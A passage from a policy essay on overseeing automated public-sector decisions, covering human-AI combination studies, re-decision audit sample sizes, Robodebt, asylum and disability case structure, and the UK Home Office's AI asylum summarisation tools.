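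Studies of other tasks support the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. For tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most eligibility decisions do, this shortfall was 0.27 standard deviations.

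The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. When the same researchers used bird photographs, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

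The same pattern also appears with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that included AI working alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

Both analyses compare the combination with one party doing every case, so neither tests routing directly. In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI divided the labour, for example by taking different sub-tasks. That favours allocation over sharing, but case routing is meant to avoid dividing a case into sub-tasks. The finding is also exploratory, and the 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which researchers assigned sub-tasks in advance. Overall, the experiments are good evidence against asking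 an official to check and correct the software's answer. They provide much less evidence on whether to divide the work by requirement or by case, because few were designed to compare the two.

### Approving and testing the system

Green criticizes human oversight mainly because people correct algorithms badly, and proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a report showing that using it is appropriate, and a public or democratically accountable body would have to approve the report.

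In the report, the agency would first check whether the use crosses a red line, such as violating human rights, that no gain in accuracy could excuse. It would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would let an algorithm do all or most of the work only if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, people should decide alone. In the two mixed situations, people should decide by default, and the agency may add an algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

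The housing claim is hard to classify under this scheme. Comparing an income with a limit takes no discretion, but deciding whether a son who is home for part of the year belongs to the household may take a lot. An agency that classified the two questions separately would automate the first and give the second to an official, which could recreate the original mismatch. It is safer to classify the decision as a whole.

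If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can do it effectively. Green wants experiments that test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. Monitoring would continue after launch. Testing them together addresses the gap that Elish found in the certification of autopilots. An experiment that compared final decisions with the right answers could reveal the housing mismatch if the test cases included a family like this one.

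Green's example of an approval process is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. National agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded. This makes the leaders who choose a system responsible for it, and they have more power over it than the officials who use it. But a council can approve only what it knows about, and the rules, records and applicants may all change after the vote.

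### Re-decision audits and how many cases they need

To test the system with a re-decision audit, the office draws real cases at random and an auditor decides each one afresh. The auditor shouldn't see the software's answer first, since even the professional radiologists moved towards the AI estimate when they saw it.

Unlike a partial review, this method doesn't require anyone to list the links between requirements in advance. An auditor who works out the couple's claim from the beginning has to decide who lives in the house and will probably use the same answer for both the income and the limit. The result will then differ from the software's, and tracing the difference will reveal the mismatch.

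The number of files the office needs to sample depends on how rare errors are. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen files contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the sample to have at least a 95% chance of containing at least one error, (1 − p)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). For small error rates, this is close to 3 ÷ p.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed if auditors recognise every error | Files needed if they recognise half |
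|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These figures hardly depend on how many decisions the office makes, as long as the sample is a small part of them. If each file takes half an hour, auditing 149 takes about 75 hours a year and auditing 2,995 takes about 1,500. A large agency could manage either. But finding one error may not show how common the problem is or what caused it.

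Errors that affect a small group are easy to miss in a random sample of all files. Suppose 1% of applicants have a working adult child who is home for part of the year, and the software gets half of them wrong. These errors then affect 0.5% of all files, and the office must review 598 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it samples only from that group, it needs 5. An office that suspects a particular problem can therefore check for it with a small sample, but it needs a large random sample to find problems that nobody suspects.

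Auditors can also be wrong, or disagree about a borderline case. If two careful officials would reach different results on 5% of files, an auditor's disagreement with the software on 2% of them is little evidence that the software is wrong. Having a second auditor decide some of the same files would show how much disagreement is normal. Adding more auditors would not uncover an error that depends on a document missing from the file.

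Re-decision audits are particularly useful alongside case routing. Confident mistakes go unseen in the claims that the software decides alone, so those claims should make up most of the sample. The results would also show whether accuracy rises with the confidence score, as it must for the threshold to work.

### Robodebt and findings that did not stop the system

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can go wrong when an agency automates whole decisions. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to recover welfare it believed it had overpaid to people who under-reported their earnings. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. When people didn't supply payslips or other proof, the scheme divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings.

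Suppose a woman works for half the year at 2,000 a fortnight and is out of work for the other 13 fortnights. She claims a benefit of 500 a fortnight only while out of work, and correctly reports no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above 100 a fortnight. Her annual income of 26,000 averages 1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only 50. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of 450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or 5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

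This is a cross-part error. The annual income and the fortnightly rule are both correct, but they cover different periods. An official who checked either the tax figure or the benefit rate alone would find no fault. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings aren't steady.

Either proposal could have prevented much of the harm. Claimants had reported their earnings every fortnight, so a routing rule could have sent everyone with uneven earnings to an official. Even if only a fifth of the debts were wrong, an audit of 14 files would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging did not fit the legislation, and under Green's proposal the agency would have had to defend the method in public.

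The appeals that followed are a harder test of system-level oversight. People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which looked at their individual circumstances much as an auditor would. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney decided in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. Decisions at that level were generally unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases, so it continued to use averaging. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

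The government therefore had the kind of finding an audit is supposed to produce, more than two years before it stopped. A similar failure is common in AI systems with several agents. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model made these classifications, so the percentages are approximate.

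An agency could commit in advance to a rule that forces a response, such as auditing 149 random files and suspending automatic decisions if three or more are wrong. This rule would stop the system in about 4% of audits if the true error rate were 0.5%, and in about 98% if it were 5%. Someone outside the department should probably have the power to apply the rule, because officials who depend on the system's savings have a reason to explain the errors away.

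### Choosing which Universal Credit claims to review

An agency can choose the files most likely to contain errors instead of drawing them at random. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing software that selects cases for its Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, staff always decide what happens to the selected claims. The department credits the wider review programme with saving £1.7 billion, but the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, reports that only 21% of reviews find a payment error.

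A targeted review can be a good way to find incorrect payments. If only 5% of all claims contain an error, for example, reviews that find one 21% of the time are about four times as productive as reviewing claims at random. The price is that 79% of reviews examine people whose payments turn out to be right. (The 21% describes the reviews in general, so it doesn't show how well the new software performs.)

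An agency can infer almost nothing from the same figure about the claims it did not review. Suppose it reviews 1,000 of 10,000 claims and finds errors in 210, or 21%. If 500 of the 10,000 claims contain errors, 290 of those are among the 9,000 unreviewed claims, a rate of 3.2%. If 1,000 contain errors, 790 are among the unreviewed claims, a rate of 8.8%. A random sample of 300 unreviewed claims would distinguish the two possibilities, since it should contain about 10 errors in the first case and about 26 in the second.

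Software that learns from past reviews may also overlook the kinds of claims that reviewers rarely checked. The agency knows the right answer only for claims that someone has reviewed, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If earlier reviewers rarely looked at families with adult children, the software will have few examples of errors in their claims and little basis for selecting them. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that the department's previous tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department keeps some of the selection criteria secret to protect the benefit system, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the new software has the same problem.

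Reviews of incorrect payments also leave out people who should have received a payment and didn't. The couple the housing office refused would have no payment to review. To find mistakes like the one in their case, an agency has to include refusals in its random sample.

### People outside the sample

One objection to system-level oversight is that no human checks most people's cases. If an office makes 100,000 decisions a year with an error rate of 2%, about 2,000 are wrong, and an audit sample of 149 will contain about three of them. The audit may improve next year's decisions, but a family that has wrongly lost its subsidy needs someone to correct this year's. UK regulators have a similar objection to spot checks.

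Defenders can reply that anyone may appeal. An appeal can give a person the full review that the office couldn't give everybody, and it draws on what applicants know, such as who lives in their house. Appeals may also uncover more errors than the audit. If the 2,000 wrong decisions were all refusals and just one family in twenty appealed, the office would learn of 100 errors instead of three.

But relying on appeals leaves the work of correcting mistakes to people the office has already harmed. Green notes that many lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that a remedy can be slow even for those who ask. Appeals also miss mistakes in the applicant's favour, and Robodebt suggests that winning an appeal protects only the person who brought it.

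The reply is much stronger if the office has to look for similar cases whenever an audit or appeal reveals an error. Once it understood the mistake in the couple's claim, it could search its records for every refusal in which the number of earners exceeded the number of household members, and reopen those cases without waiting for anyone to appeal. This would work for Robodebt too, since the government knew which debts it had based on averaging. It wouldn't work for mistakes that can't be found by searching the data, such as a caseworker's misreading of one person's asylum interview. In decisions of that kind, a person whose case isn't in the sample can only appeal.

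## How far the requirements of real cases can be separated

Restructuring a case works only if some of its requirements can be separated, or if someone can at least list the links between them in advance. Counts of how often this is true are hard to find. But asylum law, disability benefits and medicine have rules or guidance about which questions people may settle separately, and these show where many of the links are.

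### Asylum evidence that belongs together

Francois Mibanga, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, told UK officials that rebels had held and tortured him for almost three years because he belonged to a militia. The adjudicator who heard his appeal repeatedly called his account "wholly not credible" before she turned to a doctor's report. It described scars over much of his body, including two on his penis that the doctor considered consistent with electric shocks. The adjudicator thought illness might explain the scars and concluded that the report didn't help him.

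In *Francois Mibanga v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005), three Court of Appeal judges ruled that the adjudicator had made an error of law. A fact-finder must survey all the relevant evidence before reaching a conclusion, but she had decided that Mibanga's account was false and then asked whether the report changed her mind. One judge called this a "structural failing", not just a misjudgment of the evidence. The court did not decide whether Mibanga was telling the truth, and sent the case to a different adjudicator.

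Suppose a judge starts at even odds that an account is true, then finds inconsistencies that are four times as likely in a false account as in a true one. The chance that the account is true falls to 20%. If the scars are ten times as likely in a true account, the odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or a 71% chance. A judge who has already rounded 20% down to "false" will look for another explanation of the scars and never reach 71%.

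Judges don't calculate like this, but the example shows that some of the work can be divided. A doctor can judge how strongly the scars point to torture without knowing about the inconsistencies, as long as the judge combines the two before deciding. But medical evidence can also explain why someone struggles to give a coherent account, according to a ruling reported by ICLR (2017), a publisher of law reports. In that case, nobody can weigh the inconsistencies correctly without the medical report. If trauma makes inconsistencies just as likely in a true account as in a false one, they no longer count against the applicant, and the chance in the example rises to 91%.

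Later judges kept the ruling but limited it. In *HH (medical evidence; effect of Mibanga) Ethiopia* (2005), the Asylum and Immigration Tribunal held that judges may take the evidence in any order, because "one has to start somewhere". In *MN* (2020), the Court of Appeal treated a medical finding as neutral if the doctor says only that an injury is consistent with the applicant's story. It also held that a written decision may mention the expert evidence at any point, provided that the evidence formed part of the main assessment. A reviewer therefore has to follow the reasoning to detect the error, because the order of the headings doesn't reveal it.

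Judges still make this error. In *HHA v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a judge had rejected an Iraqi man's account before considering the evidence of an independent expert who had checked the warrant for his arrest. She then gave that evidence limited weight and called it "self-serving". The Home Office conceded the error. The Upper Tribunal kept none of her findings, because it could not be confident that she would have made them if she had considered the evidence properly. An error in how one part of a decision bears on another may therefore leave no part safe to reuse, so correcting a single part may not repair the decision.

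Some links are visible only in a particular file. The Upper Tribunal's *QC (verification of documents; Mibanga duty) China* (2021) gives the example of a warrant stating that a man was arrested in Afghanistan on 1 April 2020, when a fingerprint record places him in detention in Germany that day. Software could find this conflict if a designer told it to compare dates and places across documents. Mibanga's second escape would be much harder to cover with a general instruction. He said that a guard from his own tribe had helped him, and an expert on the region found this plausible because people from Mibanga's home area had no particular sympathy for the militia. A designer would have little reason to link local loyalties to a prison escape in advance.

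The links also vary with the reason for the claim. Credibility is often central, but the Upper Tribunal notes that someone who has lied about their entire past may still need protection if their country persecutes everyone who returns after seeking asylum abroad.

### Five legal questions that share the same evidence

For asylum claims made since 28 June 2022, Parliament has divided the central question, whether a fear of persecution is well founded, into smaller ones. The Upper Tribunal's *JCK (Botswana) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024) identifies five, which judges should answer in order:

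1. Does the person have a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could cause them to fear persecution?
2. Do they in fact fear it?
3. Would they be at risk of persecution if they returned?
4. Would the state fail to protect them?
5. Is there no other part of the country where they could reasonably live?

The first two answers must be more likely than not to be true, while the other three need only be reasonably likely. The Upper Tribunal expects judges to study the information about the person's country twice, first to understand the fear and then to assess the risk under the lower standard. This is a reason not to divide the five questions among five people.

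In August 2026, the Upper Tribunal confirmed in *DS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* that judges must still weigh the evidence as a whole when they answer each question. They don't have to decide whether each alleged fact, taken alone, is more likely than not. The tribunal also withdrew the suggestion in *JCK* that a judge could answer the first question by taking the claim at its highest, that is, by assuming it is true. That approach resembled assume-guarantee reasoning, because it let the judge check one part on an assumption about the rest. The judge must now make a specific finding about the person, which makes the first question harder to settle separately.

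Joining questions too closely can also cause errors. The Home Office had accepted that the man in *JCK* was a Christian and a member of the Herero tribe, but the first judge found that he had no characteristic that could cause him to fear persecution, mainly because his account of several attacks was inconsistent. The Upper Tribunal saw some merit in his complaint that the judge had overlooked what the Home Office accepted. The judge could have decided his religion and tribe without deciding whether the attacks happened, though not the risk he faced.

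The duty to consider everything is older than the five questions. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion from Open Rights Group, traces the duty to a judgment from 2000 and relies on it to criticise Home Office software that summarises asylum interviews. Together, the rulings are strong evidence that nobody should decide an asylum claim from only one part of the file. They are weaker evidence against dividing up the preparatory work, since doctors, country experts and document examiners already do separate parts of it.

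### Disability benefits and the combined effect of impairments

US disability benefits have a more promising structure for partial automation. The Social Security Administration decides whether an adult is disabled in five steps:

1. Someone who is working and earns more than a set monthly amount is not disabled.
2. The person's impairments must be severe and last, or be likely to last, at least a year, unless they are expected to cause death.
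3. Someone whose impairments match or equal an entry in an official list is disabled.
4. Someone who can still do their past work is not disabled.
5. Someone who can adjust to other work, given their remaining abilities, age, education and experience, is not disabled. Anyone else is.

The Social Security Act requires officials to consider the combined effect of all of a person's impairments, even if none would be severe enough alone. Suppose there are 100 kinds of job, and a claimant's back injury rules out 70 of them and depression rules out 60. An official who studies only the back injury correctly reports that 30 remain, and one who studies only the depression correctly reports 40. These reports are not enough to decide the claim, because the claimant can do none of the jobs if the depression rules out all 30 that the back injury leaves, but can do 30 if it rules out only jobs that the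 back injury already excludes. Pain from the back injury may also make the depression worse, in which case even the separate reports would be wrong.

The first step is different because software with reliable pay records can usually settle it without any medical evidence. Earnings above the limit end the claim, with two exceptions. Officials deduct certain costs that a person pays because of an impairment in order to work, so someone who earns 50 a month too much but spends 100 on medicine that they need for work is below the limit. A higher limit also applies to people who are blind. A designer can write both exceptions down in advance and include questions about them in the system.

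Software can refuse some claims by checking only the requirement at the first step, but it can't approve any that way. If the claimant passes that step, the office still knows nothing about the other four.

Some links later in the process also follow written rules. The agency publishes tables that combine age, education, work experience and the heaviest work a person can still do. The results below are for people who can't do their past work, have a high school education that doesn't lead directly into skilled work, and have done only unskilled jobs.

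| Age | Can do only sedentary work | Can also do light work |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 49 | Not disabled | Not disabled |
| 50 to 54 | Disabled | Not disabled |
| 55 or over | Disabled | Disabled |

Someone who checks only the claimant's age or only their physical capacity often can't tell what the result should be, but a program can easily look up the combination in the tables. Deciding what the person can still do is harder. When their limits include problems such as poor concentration, the tables are often only a guide. Officials also shouldn't apply the age bands mechanically to someone who is about to enter the next one. The written rules therefore cover the link between age and physical capacity well, but not how one person's pain and depression affect each other.

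### Treatment guidelines that conflict in one patient

Doctors often follow guidelines that each cover a single disease. In a 2005 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the geriatrician Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied several of them to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic lung disease. If her doctor had followed every guideline, she would have taken 12 medicines in 19 doses, at five times of day. The medicines would have cost her $406 a month, and she would also have had to follow a complicated programme of diet, exercise and monitoring.

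Some of the advice conflicted. Common painkillers for osteoarthritis can raise blood pressure, for example. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline advised some people with advanced nerve damage to avoid it. A reviewer who checked her osteoporosis and diabetes treatments separately, each against its own guideline, would have found nothing wrong. Boyd and colleagues warned that paying doctors for following such guidelines could reward poor care of patients like her.

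Software can check all 66 pairs of the woman's 12 medicines against a list of known interactions. In 2015 Siobhan Dumbreck and colleagues examined 12 UK guidelines to see how many serious interactions the guideline writers could have anticipated. Drugs recommended for type 2 diabetes had 133 potentially serious interactions with drugs recommended for the other 11 conditions. They also had 32 potentially serious interactions with the conditions themselves. Of these, 27 involved chronic kidney disease, so one question about a patient's kidneys would cover most of them.

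The right treatment depends on what matters to the patient as well as on how her conditions and treatments interact. Suppose that one medicine slightly lowers the woman's risk of a fracture but makes her dizzy, and that she values walking to the shops more than a small reduction in risk. Her doctor can learn that only by talking to her. In its 2016 guideline on patients with several conditions, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells clinicians to consider how conditions and treatments affect one another, how much work the treatment demands of the patient and what matters most to that person. It also warns that the evidence behind guidelines for single diseases often comes from people with no other conditions.

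The table compares the three kinds of case. The separable items are mostly facts that contribute to a decision, not the decision itself.

| Kind of case | Usually separable | Not separable | Links known in advance | Links found only in the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Date of claim, undisputed religion or ethnicity | Truth of a disputed account, risk on return | Country conditions affect both fear and risk | A fingerprint record contradicts a warrant |
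| Disability benefit | Current earnings, after listed exceptions | Combined effect of impairments | Age and physical capacity | How one person's pain affects their depression |
| Treatment of several conditions | Most test results and measurements | The overall treatment plan | Known drug interactions | Which side effects the patient will accept |

### Bundled tasks in office work

Ordinary office work has similar links, although nobody has had to define them in law. The research group Epoch AI asked why so much of this work remained unautomated when AI systems could already do hour-long software tasks about half the time. One of its explanations was that real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate. Software can write a polite reply to an email about a job, but it may not know whether the person it is writing for wants the job or when they are free to talk. It also can't follow up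 on a conversation about a project if it doesn't know what people said.

These examples come from one person's inbox, so they show what kinds of information can be missing but not how often this happens. Models have also improved greatly since then. But even a much better model can't use what two people agreed over lunch unless someone provides that information. Epoch AI notes that giving software access to a calendar is easy, whereas recording everyone's conversations would create serious privacy and security problems.

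Missing facts are a separate obstacle from not knowing which parts of a decision are linked. A housing official may know that the son's address affects both the income and the limit, but have no record of when he moved out. An office that lists every link also has to obtain the facts those links depend on.

Epoch AI also argues that splitting a large task into small ones makes each piece depend on more context and makes it harder to tell which piece caused a bad result. It therefore rejects the argument that, since people can in principle split any large task into small ones, software able to do every one-second task could do all the work in the economy. It leaves open how strongly these effects apply to different kinds of work.

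### Simplifying the rules

Defenders of restructuring can reply that some interdependence exists only because of how officials or lawmakers drafted the rules. The housing scheme, for example, could consider only the applicants and use a single income limit of 27,000. The couple earning 24,000 would then qualify wherever their son lived. Nobody would have to decide whether he belonged to the household, and the original mismatch could not occur.

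The simpler rule would leave other families worse off. A couple earning 28,000 who support a disabled adult daughter with no income qualify under the present rules, because the limit for three people is 35,000. They would no longer qualify. A couple earning 26,000 who live with a son earning 40,000 would gain a subsidy, even though their household income is 66,000. The scheme could protect the daughter's family by raising the single limit to 35,000, but it would then also pay couples without children who earn between 27,000 and 35,000. If there were 300 such couples and the subsidy were worth 2,000 a year, this would cost 600,000 a year.

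Suppose the present rules lead to 200 wrong decisions a year because figures don't match. A simpler rule would eliminate these errors but exclude 150 families whom the scheme was meant to help. Accuracy figures would not show this loss. An auditor who decided the 150 claims afresh would also refuse them, because refusal would be correct under the new rule, and the office would report 200 fewer errors and no new ones. To detect the loss, someone would have to compare the results with the scheme's purpose as well as its rules.

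The US disability tables are a more careful simplification. In *Heckler v. Campbell*, decided in 1983, the US Supreme Court allowed the agency to use them instead of asking in every case whether suitable jobs existed. The agency can settle the general question of what jobs are available in the national economy once for many claimants, but it must still assess each claimant's abilities individually. The tables also use age cutoffs, so a person limited to sedentary work can receive a different answer at 50 than at 48, even if their health has not changed.

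Redrafting the rules can't remove links that come from the facts of a case. Parliament could divide an asylum claim into five questions, but a scar and an account of torture may still have the same cause. A shorter diabetes guideline wouldn't stop its recommended drugs from interacting with a patient's other medicines. Similarly, Robodebt's income averaging failed because people's earnings still varied from one fortnight to the next.

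Lawmakers could keep a simple rule and allow exceptions for unusual circumstances. The family with the disabled daughter could then ask an official to consider the whole household, if they knew about the exception. The office could also look for such families by asking every applicant whether they support another adult. That would bring back one of the links the simpler rule removed, but only for families who answer yes. It would still miss people whose circumstances nobody had thought to ask about.

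## Whether reviewers notice what a machine-prepared extract leaves out

The person deciding a case may see an extract of the file first, even when the full file contains every fact the decision depends on. An omission from the extract is harder to catch than an error such as a wrong date, which the reader can see and question. In an interdependent case, the missing detail may also look trivial until the reader sees another part of the file. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, now gives its caseworkers two tools that prepare extracts. Its records show how hard it is to find out whether people make up for what a machine leaves out.

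### Two tools that prepare asylum files

Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the relevant Home Office country notes when a caseworker types a question about a country. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

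Both tools write new text instead of pointing to the original. A legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, compares this with an index, which might tell a caseworker that paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 of a transcript mention torture. The caseworker would then have to open the transcript to learn what those paragraphs say, whereas they could read a summary and stop there.

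Suppose a woman says on page 8 of her interview that police detained her after a protest. On page 26 she mentions that officials sealed her brother's shop the same week. A country note reports that the authorities there often seal the businesses of families they intend to prosecute. Together, the sealing of the shop and the note suggest that the police were still interested in her after they let her go.

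If the summary leaves out the shop, the caseworker has no reason to ask the policy search about sealed businesses. The search could then answer every question correctly and the caseworker would still miss the connection, so testing each tool on its own wouldn't reveal the problem. The legal opinion also cites research in which language models neglected material in the middle of long documents, which is where the shop appears.

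### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools. Each pilot compared caseworkers who had the tool with others who worked as usual. The summarisation pilot had two eight-week phases, and the table combines the cases from both.

| | Summarisation | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
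| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The caseworkers logged the information about each case themselves, and the Home Office warns that they may have remembered it inaccurately. The Home Office also chose offices for their availability rather than to represent the whole service. The tool cut the time spent reviewing transcripts by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies that the work took about 72 minutes without it and 49 minutes with it. The policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when caseworkers wrote the decision.

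Staff scored a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. Similar proportions passed in both groups, and no decision failed for a reason related to the summarisation tool. The Home Office concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions scored, but even the largest possible sample would have been small. Tuckett (2026) calculated in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 54% of decisions across the main asylum offices were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. If the pilot offices had a similar rate, and staff had scored all 334 cases with the summarisation tool and all 95 without it, the two groups could have differed by about 11 percentage points by chance. The pilot could therefore easily have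 failed to detect a tool that made one more decision in twenty unsatisfactory.

Calibre also depends on assessors noticing errors. It scores each decision from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 are satisfactory, 3 means a significant error, and 4 or 5 means a more serious error that makes the outcome unreliable. An assessor who didn't notice the sealed shop in the transcript would have no error to record. Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports that when senior caseworkers checked the technical specialists' assessments of decisions, they found only 38% satisfactory.

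The pilot's most serious limitation as a test of whether caseworkers notice omissions is that specialists read every summary first. They removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. Norris (2026), then the minister responsible for asylum, confirmed in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that specialists had reviewed all the summaries before the pilot used them.

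The specialists removed about nine of every 100 summaries the tool produced, so caseworkers never saw the faults the specialists had found. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether caseworkers would have spotted those faults. The specialists may have missed others, but nobody recorded how many of those the caseworkers caught. The pilot shows how people worked with summaries that experts had already screened, which is much easier than working with unscreened ones.

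The caseworkers' impressions can't fill this gap. Only 26 of the 60 people in the first phase answered the survey, and the Home Office discarded the second phase's six replies. Most of the 26 found that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. In 11 interviews, no one felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. But people can't report an omission they didn't notice or an influence they weren't aware of, such as the influence of the risk scores Green describes.

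### How the time saving fits with the duty to read everything

The Home Office's main safeguard is that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes, not only the summary, before deciding a claim. Norris described this requirement to Parliament on 28 April 2026, the day after the summarisation tool went live. The department's quality checks also cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted. This is in line with the Mibanga ruling.

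In a legal opinion written in March 2026, three barristers doubt that caseworkers check the summaries against the full transcripts in practice. They find it hard to see how a summary saves any time if a caseworker has to study the whole transcript to confirm that it is accurate. They suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent, since the summaries would otherwise have little point. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, goes further and argues that a summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record.

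That goes too far, because a practised reader could get through every page in either time. At 50 pages, a review of 72 minutes allows about 86 seconds a page, and one of 49 minutes about 59 seconds. A summary might also save time without making the review less thorough, by showing the reader at the start what the claim is about or by sparing them a second reading. Some people in the pilot described the summary as a refresher.

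Whether a refresher is safe depends on what the caseworker already knows. In a survey by Tuckett's inspectorate in July 2025, 73% of 252 caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the person who interviews the applicant also decides the claim. That person heard about the shop and could notice that the summary omits it, but a caseworker who takes over the claim from a colleague has only the documents.

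The pilot's published results don't include which pages caseworkers opened, so we can't tell whether they read quickly or skipped pages. Working conditions give some reason for concern. In the same survey, 84% of caseworkers thought senior managers cared more about the quantity of their work than its quality. Tuckett also reports that people typically left the job after about 11 months, so many of those reading the summaries have had little time to learn what an interview should contain.

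A duty to read everything is also different from a duty to compare the summary with the transcript. Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers don't have to verify the tools' output against the source. A caseworker could read the transcript carefully on Monday, forget about the shop, and write the decision from the summary on Friday, and still have complied with the instruction Norris described.

Critics often point out that the summaries in the pilot had no references to the transcript. The designers left references out to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said their absence reduced the time the tool saved. References would make it much easier to check what a summary contains, but they would help less with omissions, because a fact that isn't in the summary has no reference either. Gaps in the references might still provide a clue. If a summary referred to pages 1 to 20 and 35 to 50,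 an alert reader could check the pages between.

The barristers also want the software to make caseworkers open the source material and to record each step. The record would show who had opened page 26, but not who had understood its importance. They also suggest showing the applicant the summary before the decision. The woman knows what she said about her brother's shop and could ask why it is missing, without anyone rereading 50 pages. The Home Office currently gives applicants no details of the tools it uses, according to another of Norris's answers.

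The barristers think the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful, partly because it creates a risk that officials will overlook relevant facts. Their opinion is a legal argument written for a campaigning organisation, not a ruling, and they had to rely on what the Home Office had made public. They do identify a better test of quality than the pilot used, which is to measure how much of the relevant information the tools pick out and how much they miss.

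### What the Home Office has found since the rollout

After the summarisation tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, the specialists no longer screened every summary. They checked 203 between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, equal to 15% of the original 203. These figures come from the Open Rights Group's October 2026 investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, and Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

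The investigators complain that the sample of 203 summaries covers only about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases in that period. The sample is still reasonable for estimating the failure rate. If the specialists picked summaries at random, the true rate of first-stage failure is probably between 17% and 28%, however many cases there were. Checking so few summaries is a more serious problem for applicants. In the pilot, a specialist could catch a faulty summary before it reached the caseworker, but now the caseworker is nearly always the first person who could catch it.

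The 22% does not measure omissions, however. According to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if reviewers find it not useful for getting oriented in a case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. A summary that omitted the sealed shop and got everything else right could therefore pass.

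In the pilot, specialists removed 9% of summaries, but their reasons included missing information, so that figure and the later rate measure different things. The later rate may be higher because the tool got worse, the interviews were harder or the reviewers were stricter. The share of summaries with an important omission could be well above or below 22%. The Home Office could make an estimate possible by publishing the relevance scores it already has.

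Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If they had used only 1,000 summaries in that time and 15% were unfit, seven reports would cover fewer than one in twenty of the bad ones. Caseworkers may have noticed more faults than they reported, since a busy person may ignore a poor summary and read the transcript instead. But the low number of reports gives managers no grounds for assuming that staff are catching the faults.

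The policy search gets even less scrutiny. In April 2026 Norris said that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped. Tuckett found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. Inspectors also found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters without permission. Checks on the approved tools would not cover that use.

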